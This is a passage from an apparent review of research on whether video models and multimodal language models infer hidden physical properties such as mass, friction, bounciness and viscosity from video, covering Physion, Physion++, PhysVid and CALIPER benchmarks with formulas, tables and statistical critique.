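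All the models did worse than people on the trials that people found easy and better on those that people found hard. A coin toss would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the models have some alternative skill. Guessing is right about half the time, which beats people on trials that most of them got wrong.

### PhysMind: fitting a simulation to the video

By 2026, multimodal language models could attempt the test without special training. Yang and colleagues tested several of them alongside PhysMind, their system for turning a video into a simulation. PhysMind uses Google's multimodal language model Gemini-3-Flash to direct other existing models, and has no training of its own.

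PhysMind starts by reconstructing the scene. One model finds each object and follows it through the video, others estimate the distance of every point from the camera and build a 3D shape for each object, and a tracker then records the position and orientation of each shape in every frame. Next, PhysMind fits the laws of motion to these tracks. Between contacts, every object follows an exact formula. In free flight it moves along a parabola, and on a surface it slides in a straight line with a constant deceleration μg until it stops. When objects i and j collide, each receives an impulse of size

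J = (1 + e)·u/(1/mᵢ + 1/mⱼ),

where u is the speed at which they approach each other, e is the coefficient of restitution and the m's are the masses. For the 1 kg puck that hits a 4 kg target at 2 m/s in an elastic collision, this gives 2 × 2/(1 + 0.25) = 3.2 kg·m/s, and the target moves off at 3.2/4 = 0.8 m/s, as it should.

PhysMind searches for the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and mass ratios that bring the calculated paths closest to the tracked ones, measured mainly by squared distance. It then runs the fitted simulation past the end of the video, and Gemini-3-Flash answers the question from the resulting paths and contacts. When two objects that no earlier contact has linked meet in the simulation, the observed motion doesn't determine the values needed, so PhysMind borrows them from objects that look similar or from general expectations about the kind of object.

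Yang and colleagues tested models on 384 Physion++ trials from five scenarios with rigid objects, leaving out the dominoes, water and cloth. PhysMind was right on 59.64% of the trials. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the other models, scored 58.07%, Gemini-3-Flash without the simulation scored 51.56%, and random guesses scored 48.96%. PhysMind's lead over GPT-5.5 is six trials, and each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the lead is too small to show that PhysMind is better. People scored 60%, close to PhysMind, but they judged all 768 trials, including the scenarios that Yang and colleagues left out.

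Yang and colleagues also counted a matched pair as correct only when both answers were right. PhysMind answered both correctly in 27.09% of pairs, and random guessing did so in 22.92%. This small gap is misleading because random answers differ within half of all pairs, while a real system may give the same answer to both videos far more often. The correct answers in a pair are always opposite, so a system that gives the same answer twice gets exactly one right. The published scores therefore determine how often each system gave different answers to the two videos.

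| System | Trials right, of 384 | Pairs told apart correctly | Same answer to both videos | Pairs told apart the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMind | 229 | 52 | 125 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 223 | 43 | 137 | 12 |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 198 | 28 | 142 | 22 |
| Random guesses | 188 | 44 | 100 | 48 |

In each pair of videos, the hidden property causes contact in one and prevents it in the other. PhysMind gave the same answer to both videos in 65% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 71%. When the answers differed, PhysMind had them the right way round in 52 of 67 pairs and GPT-5.5 in 43 of 55, or 78% each, so both systems do pick up something about the hidden property. Gemini-3-Flash on its own was right in 28 of 50 such pairs, little better than chance.

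The way the models received the videos may explain part of this. Gemini models got the whole clip, while models that don't accept video got 16 still frames. For a ten-second clip, that is one frame about every 0.6 seconds, and a short slide or a bounce can begin and end between two frames. The full video may then show enough to infer the property when the frames don't. It is less likely that the models lost track of the target objects. When Yang and colleagues retested several models with the red and yellow marking visible throughout, only Gemini-3-Flash improved, from 51.56% to 54.17%.

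PhysMind does much better on CLEVRER, an older benchmark with simple shapes that slide and collide on a tabletop. On questions about what would have happened if one object had been absent, PhysMind answered 70.58% correctly and GPT-5.5 51.33%. On a sample of 100 scenes, PhysMind's score on these questions fell from 71.89% to 16.22% when it had the reconstructed paths but could not run the simulation. Yang and colleagues examined 117 of its errors by hand and traced 92% to mistakes in building the simulated world, such as a badly tracked object or a collision at the wrong moment. Physion++ scenes contain more irregular shapes and more objects hidden behind others, so these errors are probably at least as common there. With an explicit simulation, a person can at least look up the mass ratio behind an answer, which is not possible with a language model's reply.

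### The older benchmark: equal scores, different answers

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests physical prediction in eight scenarios, such as falling towers, rolling objects, dominoes and draped cloth. People watched the first 1.5 seconds of each clip and said whether the red object would touch the yellow one. For each scenario, 100 people each judged all 150 clips. Some clips were misjudged by nearly everyone, and in many of these an object was on the brink of falling or something unlikely happened after the video stopped. People seem to have predicted what usually happens, as the "noisy Newton" account of mass judgments would also suggest.

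The best video-based models in 2021 averaged about 64% accuracy across the eight scenarios, compared with about 75% for people. A readout with access to a model's predicted frames did no better than one with only the observed frames.

In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, including Meta's V-JEPA 2. They froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a readout on about 8,000 labelled clips to answer the contact question. Across eight training runs from different random starting points, V-JEPA 2 averaged 73.2% on the test clips, against 74.2% for people. Two other frozen models of the same size scored lower. VideoMAE v2, which learned from video by filling in missing patches, reached 67.7%, and DINOv2, which learned from still images, reached 66.9%.

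V-JEPA 2 and people scored nearly the same but often disagreed on individual clips. Li and colleagues compared the majority answer of the eight readouts for each clip with the majority answer of about 100 people, and the two differed on 26.4% of clips. When they split the people into two random halves, the halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8%. They conclude that V-JEPA 2 reaches its score by a different strategy than people use, probably by picking up statistical regularities in the visible scene instead of simulating what happens next.

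They also express agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

V-JEPA 2 and people agreed on 73.6% of clips. Given how often each answered "yes", they would agree on about 49% by chance, so κ is 0.48. κ was 0.91 between the two halves of the human group and 0.80 between two groups of readouts trained on the same frozen model. The choice of random starting point therefore explains only part of the disagreement with people.

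### How much disagreement to expect

The 4.8% baseline is much too strict because it compares the majority answers of two groups of about 50 people, which hides disagreement between individuals. If 70% of people would say "yes" to a clip, two people chosen at random would disagree about it 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but two groups of 50 would almost never have different majorities. The 4.8% therefore measures how stable the majority answer is, not how similarly two people reason.

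A fairer baseline is how often one person disagrees with the majority, which can be roughly estimated from the 2021 data. Bear and colleagues classed 68% of clips as easy (more than two-thirds of people got them right), 22% as near chance, and 10% as hard (fewer than a third got them right). If people averaged 90%, 50% and 20% on these three groups, or 74.2% overall, a single person would disagree with the majority on 10% of the easy clips, about half of the middle group and 20% of the hard ones. That is roughly 20% of all clips. By this estimate, V-JEPA 2, at 26.4%, disagrees with the majority somewhat more often than a typical person does, not five times as often as any person. Li and colleagues have every individual answer, so the exact figure could be calculated.

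It also matters how much disagreement there would be if V-JEPA 2's errors had nothing to do with people's. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed this comparison for image recognition. If two viewers have accuracies p and q and make their errors independently, one is right and the other wrong with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

With p = 0.732 and q = 0.742, unrelated errors would produce disagreement on 39% of the clips. The majority of a group is usually right more often than its average member. If the human majority was right on about 79% of the clips, as the breakdown above suggests, the expected disagreement is 37%. The observed disagreement is 26.4%, well below both figures, so V-JEPA 2 and people are wrong about the same clips more often than they would be if their errors were unrelated. Error consistency, the measure Geirhos and colleagues use to correct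 for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, is about 0.3, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

Raw agreement is a poor guide for the same reason. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, gives the example of two viewers who are each right 95% of the time. Even if their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of items because both are nearly always right. Viewers who think alike can also disagree often when their accuracies are near 74%.

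Some other evidence from Li and colleagues does support a difference between models and people. On average, two models both failed on 41% of the clips that at least one of them got wrong. For a model and people, the overlap was 26%. Some of the errors the models share may come from their readouts, though, because all three models had the same kind of readout trained on the same clips. The readouts were large enough to do a good deal of reasoning themselves. V-JEPA 2's scored 90.6% on the training clips and 73.2% on new ones, which suggests that the readouts partly memorised the training clips.

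On clips that fewer than half of the people got right, V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4% and people scored 30.7%. Li and colleagues rightly don't call this superiority, since they selected the clips for people's errors. They treat it as a sign that models and people find different clips difficult, and the correlation between clip difficulty for models and for people is only 0.38. But a model whose difficulties were unrelated to people's would score its usual 73% on these clips. V-JEPA 2 fell to chance, so most of what made the clips hard for people evidently made them hard for the model too.

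### Where the scores differ

| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 83.8% | 70.6% | 80.3% |
| Containment | 80.8% | 72.2% | 76.0% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 74.6% | 87.7% |
| Drop | 69.7% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Cloth | 60.9% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 57.5% | 68.7% |

Each scenario has 150 clips, so a model's score has a standard error of three to four points. Gaps of four or five points mean little, but three gaps are much larger. V-JEPA 2 beat people by 11.8 points when objects were attached to each other, for example a ring on a post. People beat V-JEPA 2 by 11.8 points on rolling and sliding and by 10.5 on dominoes. Li and colleagues take this to mean that V-JEPA 2 is good at geometry and weak at predicting chains of future events. They discount the rolling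 result because some of those clips are sensitive to how the simulator draws a ledge.

The domino test is the better evidence. V-JEPA 2 did no better on it than DINOv2, which learned from still images alone. Whatever V-JEPA 2 learned about motion from a million hours of video didn't help this readout follow a chain of toppling blocks.

These differences have little to do with hidden properties. Tung and colleagues built Physion++ because benchmarks like Physion gave all objects the same density and bounciness, so viewers could answer from shapes and positions. Bear and colleagues left wider ranges of mass and friction for later work. V-JEPA 2's 73.2% and its weakness on dominoes are therefore not evidence of whether it infers mass.

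### What predicts disagreement

To find out what drives the disagreement, Li and colleagues took 89 measurements from the simulator for each clip. Sixty-six described things fixed or observable before the video stopped, such as object counts, speeds and collisions so far, along with some quantities that viewers cannot see directly, such as mass and friction. The other 23 described what happened afterwards, such as the time of contact and the length of the chain of collisions. They then trained standard statistical models on each set to predict the gap between the share of "yes" answers from V-JEPA 2's readouts and the share from people.

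The measurements from before the stop predicted the gap worse than always guessing the average would (R² of −0.32), while the later measurements reached an R² of 0.29. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap comes more from how models and people treat unseen outcomes than from how they read the visible scene.

The evidence for this is weak. When the task was only to separate clips with large gaps from clips with small ones, the early measurements had an AUROC of 0.63 and the later ones 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The early measurements therefore carry some information, and the negative R² may be mostly due to the statistical models overfitting 66 inputs.

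There is also a simpler explanation for the advantage of the later measurements. Two viewers who both answer a yes-or-no question correctly must agree, so they can disagree only on clips that one of them gets wrong. Anything that identifies difficult clips will therefore help predict disagreement, whatever strategy each viewer uses. A long chain of collisions after the video stops makes a clip difficult for anyone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their later measurements are tied to the correct answer by construction, and they call the analysis suggestive. They propose settling the question with experiments that alter the scenes.

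In about 38 of the 1,200 clips (3.2%), the objects are already touching when the video stops, so the viewer has nothing to predict. V-JEPA 2 and people disagreed on 10.5% of these clips and 26.8% of the others, but the 10.5% is only four clips. Among the other clips, disagreement did not increase with the time left until the outcome, as it might if V-JEPA 2's predictions simply became less accurate further into the future.

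The comparison tests what a readout can extract from V-JEPA 2's representations of the visible frames. Li and colleagues note that the model may be able to simulate more than this. They found, as earlier probing work had, that physical information is easiest to read from the middle layers of the network. The comparison does not test whether V-JEPA 2 would use that information when predicting future frames.

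Confidence matters as much as accuracy when a model is used to choose actions. V-JEPA 2's readouts were poorly calibrated, with an average gap of about 17 percentage points between their confidence and how often they were right. They were also nearly unanimous on many clips that divided people, about three times as many as the clips where people were nearly unanimous and the readouts were divided. Part of this difference is an artefact, because eight readouts of one frozen network tend to agree more than 100 different people do. It is still a reason not to treat agreement among copies of a model as a sign that an action is safe.

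### V-JEPA 2 on hidden properties

Li and colleagues also ran V-JEPA 2 on Physion++ as a check on their main result. It scored 70.4%, well above SlotFormer's 56.7% and the 60% that Tung and colleagues measured for people. Its answers differed from the human majority on 50.1% of trials. If the human majority were right 60% of the time, unrelated errors would produce about 46% disagreement. V-JEPA 2 made many of the same errors as people on Physion, but its answers on Physion++ seem unrelated to theirs. However, few people judged each Physion++ trial, so their majority answer is unreliable, and this alone would raise the disagreement.

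This is the most promising score so far for a video model on hidden properties. Li and colleagues report it only as supplementary evidence, because the clips and procedure were not identical to those of their main test. It is also unclear where the accuracy comes from. If the clips kept their matched pairs, it could not have come from the opening picture after the curtain, but it might have come from the short stretch of motion that follows. Testing V-JEPA 2 without that early motion, as Tung and colleagues did with the 2023 models, would show whether it carries a property from one scene to the next. Its score on whole pairs would show how often its answer changes when the property does.

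### Surprise at flipped videos

Researchers can also test a latent predictive model without a trained readout. For V-JEPA, the model family that includes V-JEPA 2, they can measure how far the predictions are from what actually follows, and they call a large error "surprise". Earlier work found that V-JEPA's errors were larger for physically impossible events, such as an object jumping from one place to another, than for possible ones. But such jumps almost never occur in ordinary video, so the model might be reacting to unusual motion without having learned any physics.

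In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, an abstract presented at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They flipped videos from two benchmarks, GRASP and IntPhys, left to right or upside down, or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the basic statistics of the motion. A mirrored video still obeys the laws of physics, but in an upside-down video objects fall upwards. In a reversed video, a book that slid to a stop starts to move by itself and speeds up.

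On GRASP, V-JEPA's measured surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirror images, as expected of a model that has learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, the results were the opposite. Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier claims overstated V-JEPA's grasp of physics.

Reversal is the weakest of the three tests. A ball in free flight still obeys the laws of physics when the video is reversed, and so do two balls that collide elastically, so a model can be right to show little surprise at some reversed videos. Mirroring is a stronger test, because no law of everyday mechanics distinguishes left from right. At least part of V-JEPA's surprise on IntPhys must therefore come from something other than physics, such as the usual layout of a scene or direction of movement. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and Hu and colleagues are still extending the work to other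 models and to direct comparisons with people.

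## Estimating bounce, thickness, friction and mass from pretrained models

V-JEPA 2's 70.4% on Physion++ came from yes-or-no questions about contact. A model can answer such a question correctly with only a rough estimate of the hidden property, or wrongly with an exact one if it misjudges what follows. Zhan and colleagues used a more direct test, estimating the property itself, for the bounciness of balls, the viscosity (thickness) of liquids and the friction of sliding objects. Readouts trained on V-JEPA 2 did well on simulated videos and much worse on most real ones. In *CALIPER*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) tested the combined effect of mass and friction. In a simple scene with a fixed camera, V-JEPA 2 scored almost the same as a network with random weights.

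### The PhysVid clips

Zhan and colleagues' dataset, PhysVid, contains clips of a ball dropping and rebounding, a column of liquid falling and spreading into a puddle, or a block sliding across a floor and slowing down. For each property, they used a physics simulator to make 10,000 training clips and two test sets of 1,000 clips each. The first test set has the same mix of cameras and colours as the training clips. For the second, they made the bouncing balls blue, a colour no training ball had, lowered the camera and dropped the balls from higher up. Both test sets cover the same range of bounciness, so if a model scores worse on the second, the change of scene is the cause.

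A third test set has 100 real clips for each property. The bouncing-ball clips come from YouTube, and Zhan and colleagues measured the drop and bounce heights by hand. For viscosity, they poured 12 liquids, from coffee to maple syrup, through a funnel at a fixed height and took the viscosities from reference tables. For friction, they let small objects slide down a slope onto a flat surface. To measure the friction coefficient μ, they dragged each object along the surface at constant speed with a spring gauge and divided the force reading by the object's weight.

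These real values are less certain than the simulator's. Bounciness ranges from 0.44 for a tomato to 0.98 for a tennis ball, and the tennis ball's value looks too high. Tournament rules require a tennis ball dropped from 254 cm to rebound to between 135 and 147 cm, which gives a coefficient of restitution of about 0.75. Such errors would lower every method's score on the real clips.

### An oracle that reads only the motion

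Zhan and colleagues checked that the clips contain information about the three properties with an "oracle", a hand-designed method that measures the one visual cue that should matter according to physics.

For a bouncing ball, the oracle finds the ball in every frame and rescales its height so that the floor is 0 and the starting point is 1. This removes the effects of the ball's size in the picture and its distance from the camera. A small neural network then estimates bounciness from the sequence of heights.

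For a liquid, the oracle measures the puddle's area in each frame, divides it by the area at first contact, and takes the inverse of the growth rate as a measure of thickness, because thick liquids spread slowly. This works only because every pour has the same volume, nozzle and height. If the volume were unknown, a fast-spreading puddle could be a little thin liquid or a lot of thicker liquid.

Friction takes more geometry, since the sliding object moves towards or away from the camera. The oracle uses the four corners of the object's top surface to convert the picture into a view from directly above, and then fits a parabola to the object's path:

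x = αt² + βt + c.

The deceleration is 2|α|, so μ = 2|α|/g. For example, if |α| is 0.98 m/s², μ is 0.2.

The oracle's estimates correlate with the true values at 0.98 or higher on both simulated test sets and at 0.80 to 0.87 on real video, so all three properties can be recovered from the motion in these clips. An automatic system might do much worse, because the oracle gets help that no robot would have. In simulated clips it receives the exact outline of each object, and in real clips Zhan and colleagues corrected the outlines and marked the corners by hand.

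Correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores scale. A model that predicted half the true bounciness for every ball would have a correlation of 1. Zhan and colleagues chose correlation because they cared about the order of the values and because the true values are hard to determine, especially for viscosity. But a robot that has to stop a sliding object before an edge needs accurate values.

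### Reading a frozen model with a trained query

Zhan and colleagues tested two pretrained video models, V-JEPA 2 and the video diffusion model DynamiCrafter, which animates still images. They froze both and trained only a small readout for each property.

A frozen model turns a clip into many lists of numbers, one for each small patch of the picture at each moment. If r₁, r₂ and so on are these lists, the readout has to decide which of them matter. It does so with a query q, a list of numbers that it learns in training. The readout compares q with every patch and uses the results as weights in an average:

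p = Σ softmax(q·rᵢ)·rᵢ.

The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, so the patches most similar to the query get the most weight. A query could learn to pick out the patches that show the ball at the top of its bounce. The readout does this at every layer of the model, averages the results, and passes the average to a small network that outputs the property. For the diffusion model, Zhan and colleagues first add noise to the clip, as in the model's training.

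They also trained a second version that takes two clips from the same viewpoint and decides which shows the higher value. They scored it by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the previous section.

The readout is a fairly powerful probe because it can combine evidence from different moments. PhysVid doesn't test whether V-JEPA 2's own predictor uses bounciness when it predicts the next moment.

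### Good in simulation, weak on real video

The table gives the correlation between estimated and true values on the three test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's multimodal language model, received the clips as still frames and had no training on the task.

| Property | Method | Familiar simulation | Shifted simulation | Real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounciness | Oracle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
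| Bounciness | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Bounciness | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Bounciness | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Viscosity | Oracle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Viscosity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Viscosity | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Viscosity | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Friction | Oracle | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Friction | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
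| Friction | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Friction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A straight-line fit to V-JEPA 2's estimates explains 79% of the variation in bounciness on familiar simulated clips, 42% on shifted ones and 14% on real ones (these are squared correlations). The correlation on real clips has a standard error of about 0.09 because there are only 100 of them, so it is probably above zero but far below the oracle's 0.87. DynamiCrafter's correlation of 0.10 could be chance. The oracle's correlation falls much less between simulation and reality, so noisy labels and awkward camera angles explain only part of the models' decline.

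V-JEPA 2's readout was almost perfect at picking the bouncier of two real balls, with an AUC of 0.99. Two clips from one viewpoint share the same camera and background, so the effects of these on the features largely cancel out in a comparison, but not in an estimate from a single clip. The frozen model's features evidently contain some information about bounciness in real videos too, but a readout trained on simulated balls can't convert it to the right scale.

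### Why friction transfers worst

Even comparing friction between objects failed on real video. V-JEPA 2's AUC was 0.97 in familiar simulation but 0.48, about chance, on real clips. In one example from Zhan and colleagues, the readout ranked two sliding objects in the wrong order with high confidence.

They suspect that the simulated floor helped, because the readout could judge speed against its grid lines, which real tables lack. The simulated blocks were also all the same size. As the first section explained, converting a deceleration in the picture into μ requires the true size of something in the scene. With identical blocks, a readout can learn one fixed conversion that fails on a toy brick or a plastic disc. The encoder is less likely to be the problem, because *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports that speed and acceleration can be read from the early layers of large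 video encoders.

The range of friction also differed. Simulated values ran from 0 to 0.2, while real ones reached 0.544 for a toy brick on a towel. An object that starts at 1 m/s slides about 25 cm when μ is 0.2 and only 9 cm when μ is 0.544, so many of the real slides were shorter than any in the readout's training data at that speed.

Zhan and colleagues then trained the readouts further on real friction clips whose objects and surfaces did not appear in the test. V-JEPA 2's correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.73 and DynamiCrafter's from 0.25 to 0.80, close to the oracle's 0.83. V-JEPA 2's AUC in comparisons rose from 0.48 to 0.87.

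This shows that the frozen features support a much better estimate than the first result suggested, but it doesn't prove that the readout learned to measure deceleration. The 100 test clips combine two objects with three surfaces, so they contain at most six values of μ. One test surface is a grey towel and one training surface is a red towel, so a readout that learned that towels are rough would score better on the test without using motion. Scores on single frames from the same clips would show how much of the improvement comes from appearance.

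### Language models and familiar liquids

Zhan and colleagues tested three multimodal language models: Qwen2.5-VL-Max from Alibaba, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 16 frames from a clip and a prompt that described the property and illustrated its scale with examples, such as a viscosity of 1 for water and 5,000 for honey. In the comparison task, the models received frames from two clips and estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely the first was to have the higher value.

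The researchers tried several prompt variations on Gemini: numbering the frames, putting black frames between the two clips, giving worked examples, and explaining the oracle's method step by step. Worked examples were best for absolute values and the step-by-step explanation was best for comparisons, so they used those in the main test. But they compared the prompts on only 20 clips from each test set. With worked examples, Gemini's correlation was 0.39 on 20 familiar simulated bounces and 0.04 in the main test.

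Gemini can misjudge an object's bounciness because it misses the motion needed to calculate it. In one clip, a simulated ball with a bounciness of 0.933 fell and sprang back up, but Gemini wrote that the ball lay motionless on the floor and gave its bounciness as 0. With the oracle's method in the prompt, it worked through all the steps but reached 0 again because it still reported no movement. After an example clip with the correct answer, it described the fall and rebound and answered 0.92.

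The language models' AUC scores in the comparison task differ sharply between simulated and real liquids:

| Clips | Qwen2.5-VL-Max | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, familiar simulation | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Bouncing balls, real | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Liquids, familiar simulation | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Liquids, real | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Sliding objects, familiar simulation | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
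| Sliding objects, real | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Zhan and colleagues suspect that the models rely on an appearance prior, meaning that they recognise the liquid, or the object and surface, and answer from what they know about it. A simulated liquid has a random colour and no name, so its appearance doesn't reveal its thickness. But maple syrup is recognisable, and the models' training text includes the fact that it is thicker than coffee. The true viscosities in this test come from reference tables of the kind found in such text. *PhyVLLM* (2025) likewise argues that video language models in general fail on physical dynamics because they match by appearance.

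The friction scores support this explanation. On real sliding objects, Gemini's AUC was 0.97 and the oracle's was 0.87. The oracle uses only motion, whereas Gemini's input also shows whether the surface is a towel. The bounce results fit less well, because all three models stayed near chance on real balls, even though a tomato and a tennis ball are as easy to recognise as syrup. Perhaps most of the balls in the YouTube clips bounce too similarly for recognition to help.

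A prior based on appearance misleads a robot when an object is heavier or lighter than it looks and the robot chooses its grip by sight. A fair test of whether a model infers physical properties from motion needs clips in which appearance reveals nothing about them, such as clips of water and syrup dyed the same colour.

### CALIPER: two practice collisions, then a prediction

Mehta and Baviskar applied this principle in simulated scenes where a puck of fixed mass hits a box head-on. The box's size, proportions and colour are independent of its mass (0.15 to 0.75 kg) and its friction (0.12 to 0.32). Each trial has three collisions with the same box. The first two, at 0.45 and 0.75 m/s, play in full and show how far the box slides. The third, at a new speed, stops at the moment of contact, and the task is to predict how far the box will slide.

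A frozen model turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a linear readout uses these numbers and the puck's speed to predict the distance. To check that the readout relies on the practice clips, Mehta and Baviskar also replaced them with clips of a different box. Any accuracy that remained after the swap couldn't have come from the box's own behaviour.

For a puck of mass m₁ that hits a box of mass m₂ at speed u, the earlier formulas for collisions and sliding combine to give a slide of

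L = K·u², where K = [m₁(1 + e)/(m₁ + m₂)]²/(2μg).

For a given impact speed, how far the box slides depends only on the number K. A box that slides 5 cm after a hit at 0.45 m/s will slide 5 × (0.6/0.45)² = 8.9 cm after a hit at 0.6 m/s, whether it is heavy on a smooth floor or light on a rough one. CALIPER therefore tests whether a readout can carry evidence about mass and friction from one collision to the next, but the readout can score well without telling the two apart. Predicting the force needed to lift the box would require separating them, because that force depends on mass and not on friction.

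### Why a clean scene cannot rank models

Mehta and Baviskar compared eight ways of representing a clip. Two come from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which were trained on video. Three come from DINOv2, VC-1 and R3M, image models that process one frame at a time; the last two were built for robotics. The other three are trivial baselines: raw pixels, differences between successive frames, and the output of a network with random weights.

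The test used two scenes with the same physics. The clean scene has a fixed camera, fixed lighting and an empty table. In the varied scene, the camera position, lighting, floor tint and two extra objects change from clip to clip, even within a trial. The table shows R² for the predicted log slide over 2,000 trials. The last column comes from a follow-up test in which the readout picked a push speed to reach a given distance and the simulator carried out the push.

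| Input to the readout | R², clean scene | R², varied scene | Median miss, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 mm |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 mm |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 mm |
| Random network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |
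| Puck speed only | 0.524 | 0.514 | 19.0 mm |

In the clean scene, the practice clips raised every representation's R² by about 0.5. Swapping them for another box's clips removed the gain, so the readouts were using evidence about the specific box. But the best and worst representations differed by only 0.02, and raw pixels did as well as V-JEPA 2.

This happens because the camera never moves. Each resting place of the box produces its own pattern of pixels, which a linear readout can turn into a distance. A random network changes the pattern but keeps enough information for the readout to learn the distance. In the varied scene, the same pixel position can mean different distances, so a representation helps only if it separates the box's movement from the change of camera. The spread between best and worst grows to 0.498, and the random network does no better than the puck's speed alone.

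Clean scenes cannot rank models when there is a lot of training data. With only 75 training trials, the clean scene does separate the representations, with scores ranging from 0.931 for VideoMAE to 0.720 for DINOv2. But this ranking is misleading, because it puts the random network (0.741) above DINOv2, and in the varied scene V-JEPA 2 leads VideoMAE by a wide margin with the same number of trials.

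The varied scene is fairly easy. Subtracting one frame from the next, which involves no learning, beat every pretrained model except V-JEPA 2. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that their camera changes are small enough for the difference image still to show where the box moved. V-JEPA 2's readout was also trained on the same kind of varied scene it was tested on, so its 0.974 is comparable to its high score on the familiar simulated clips in PhysVid. CALIPER has no real videos, so it can't show how far the score would drop on them.

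PhysVid varies its cameras, which avoids the worst of this problem. But it reports no baseline with a random network or raw pixels, so it is unclear how much of the success in simulation came from V-JEPA 2 and how much from a powerful readout trained on 10,000 clips.

Neither study tested people. The closest human result is the curling experiment by Neupärtl and colleagues, but the numbers aren't comparable because the readout is trained on hundreds of trials with exact speeds, and the slides in CALIPER are at most 28 cm long.

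In the push-speed test, a first step towards action, V-JEPA 2's readout brought the box to within 10 mm of the goal in 82% of pushes. A readout given the true mass and friction managed 91%, and one given no information about the box managed 28%. If an edge lay 10 mm beyond the goal and half of V-JEPA 2's larger misses were overshoots, about 9% of pushes would send the box over the edge. The readout targets the goal itself, with no allowance for its own error.

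### What probes miss

Mehta and Baviskar also trained linear probes to read mass and friction from the practice clips, and found that the scores depend on details that papers often leave out. Models that process one frame at a time produce a separate list of numbers for each frame, and researchers can either average the lists or join them end to end. Joining them raised the friction probe's R² on the random network from 0.361 to 0.672, above the 0.633 that VC-1 reached with the same treatment, but didn't change the random network's predictions of the slide.

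Mehta and Baviskar also tested whether predictions depend on what a probe finds. They deleted the feature directions that encoded mass until no linear probe could find it, then retrained the prediction readout. With raw pixels in the clean scene, the deletion lowered the readout's R² by only 0.001, although the probe had read mass almost perfectly. In the varied scene, the same deletion lowered it by 0.350. Raw pixels record the box's position in every frame, so in the clean scene the readout could get the information without the deleted directions. A probe score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of whether a prediction relies on the property, even for one representation of one task.

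*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the probe in tests of whether frozen models can tell possible events from impossible ones. On pairs of nearly identical videos with opposite answers, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 got both videos right in 47.9% of pairs, and an attention probe, which can attend to different moments, did so in 94.4%. For the newer V-JEPA 2.1, the figures were 43.2% and 92.5%. On a second benchmark, VideoMAE ranked last of six models with the linear probe and first with the attention probe, so a model's rank depends partly on how well it suits the probe.

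Mehta and Baviskar propose three checks for anyone building such a benchmark. The first is to run the simulator without any model and confirm that changing the property changes the outcome. In an earlier benchmark of their own, 13 of the 20 combinations of task and property had no measurable effect. In one task the object only fell, so neither its mass nor its friction could affect the outcome. The second check is to compare the best model with raw pixels and a random network. The third is to swap or delete the evidence before claiming that a model uses it.

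### From an estimate to a prediction

CALIPER forecasts the slide with a separate readout instead of V-JEPA 2's predictor. In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) trained a small predictor to forecast V-JEPA 2's features of a future frame, and measured how much knowing an object's physics helps. Their simulated T-shaped blocks look alike but differ in friction, bounciness and resistance to turning. Before each forecast, the system pushes the block three times and summarizes its response in eight numbers.

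On 512 new blocks, this summary lowered the error of one-second forecasts by 11.6% to 12.8%, with improvement in all eight training runs. To find what limited this modest gain, Jin and Chou gave the predictor the true physical values. Even these lowered the error by only 6.9% to 7.8% when the object's position was fed into the predictor in the usual way. Physical properties affect the future picture only by changing where the block ends up, and the predictor had trouble turning a position into the right features. A small added component that makes this conversion easier roughly tripled the gain from the true values.

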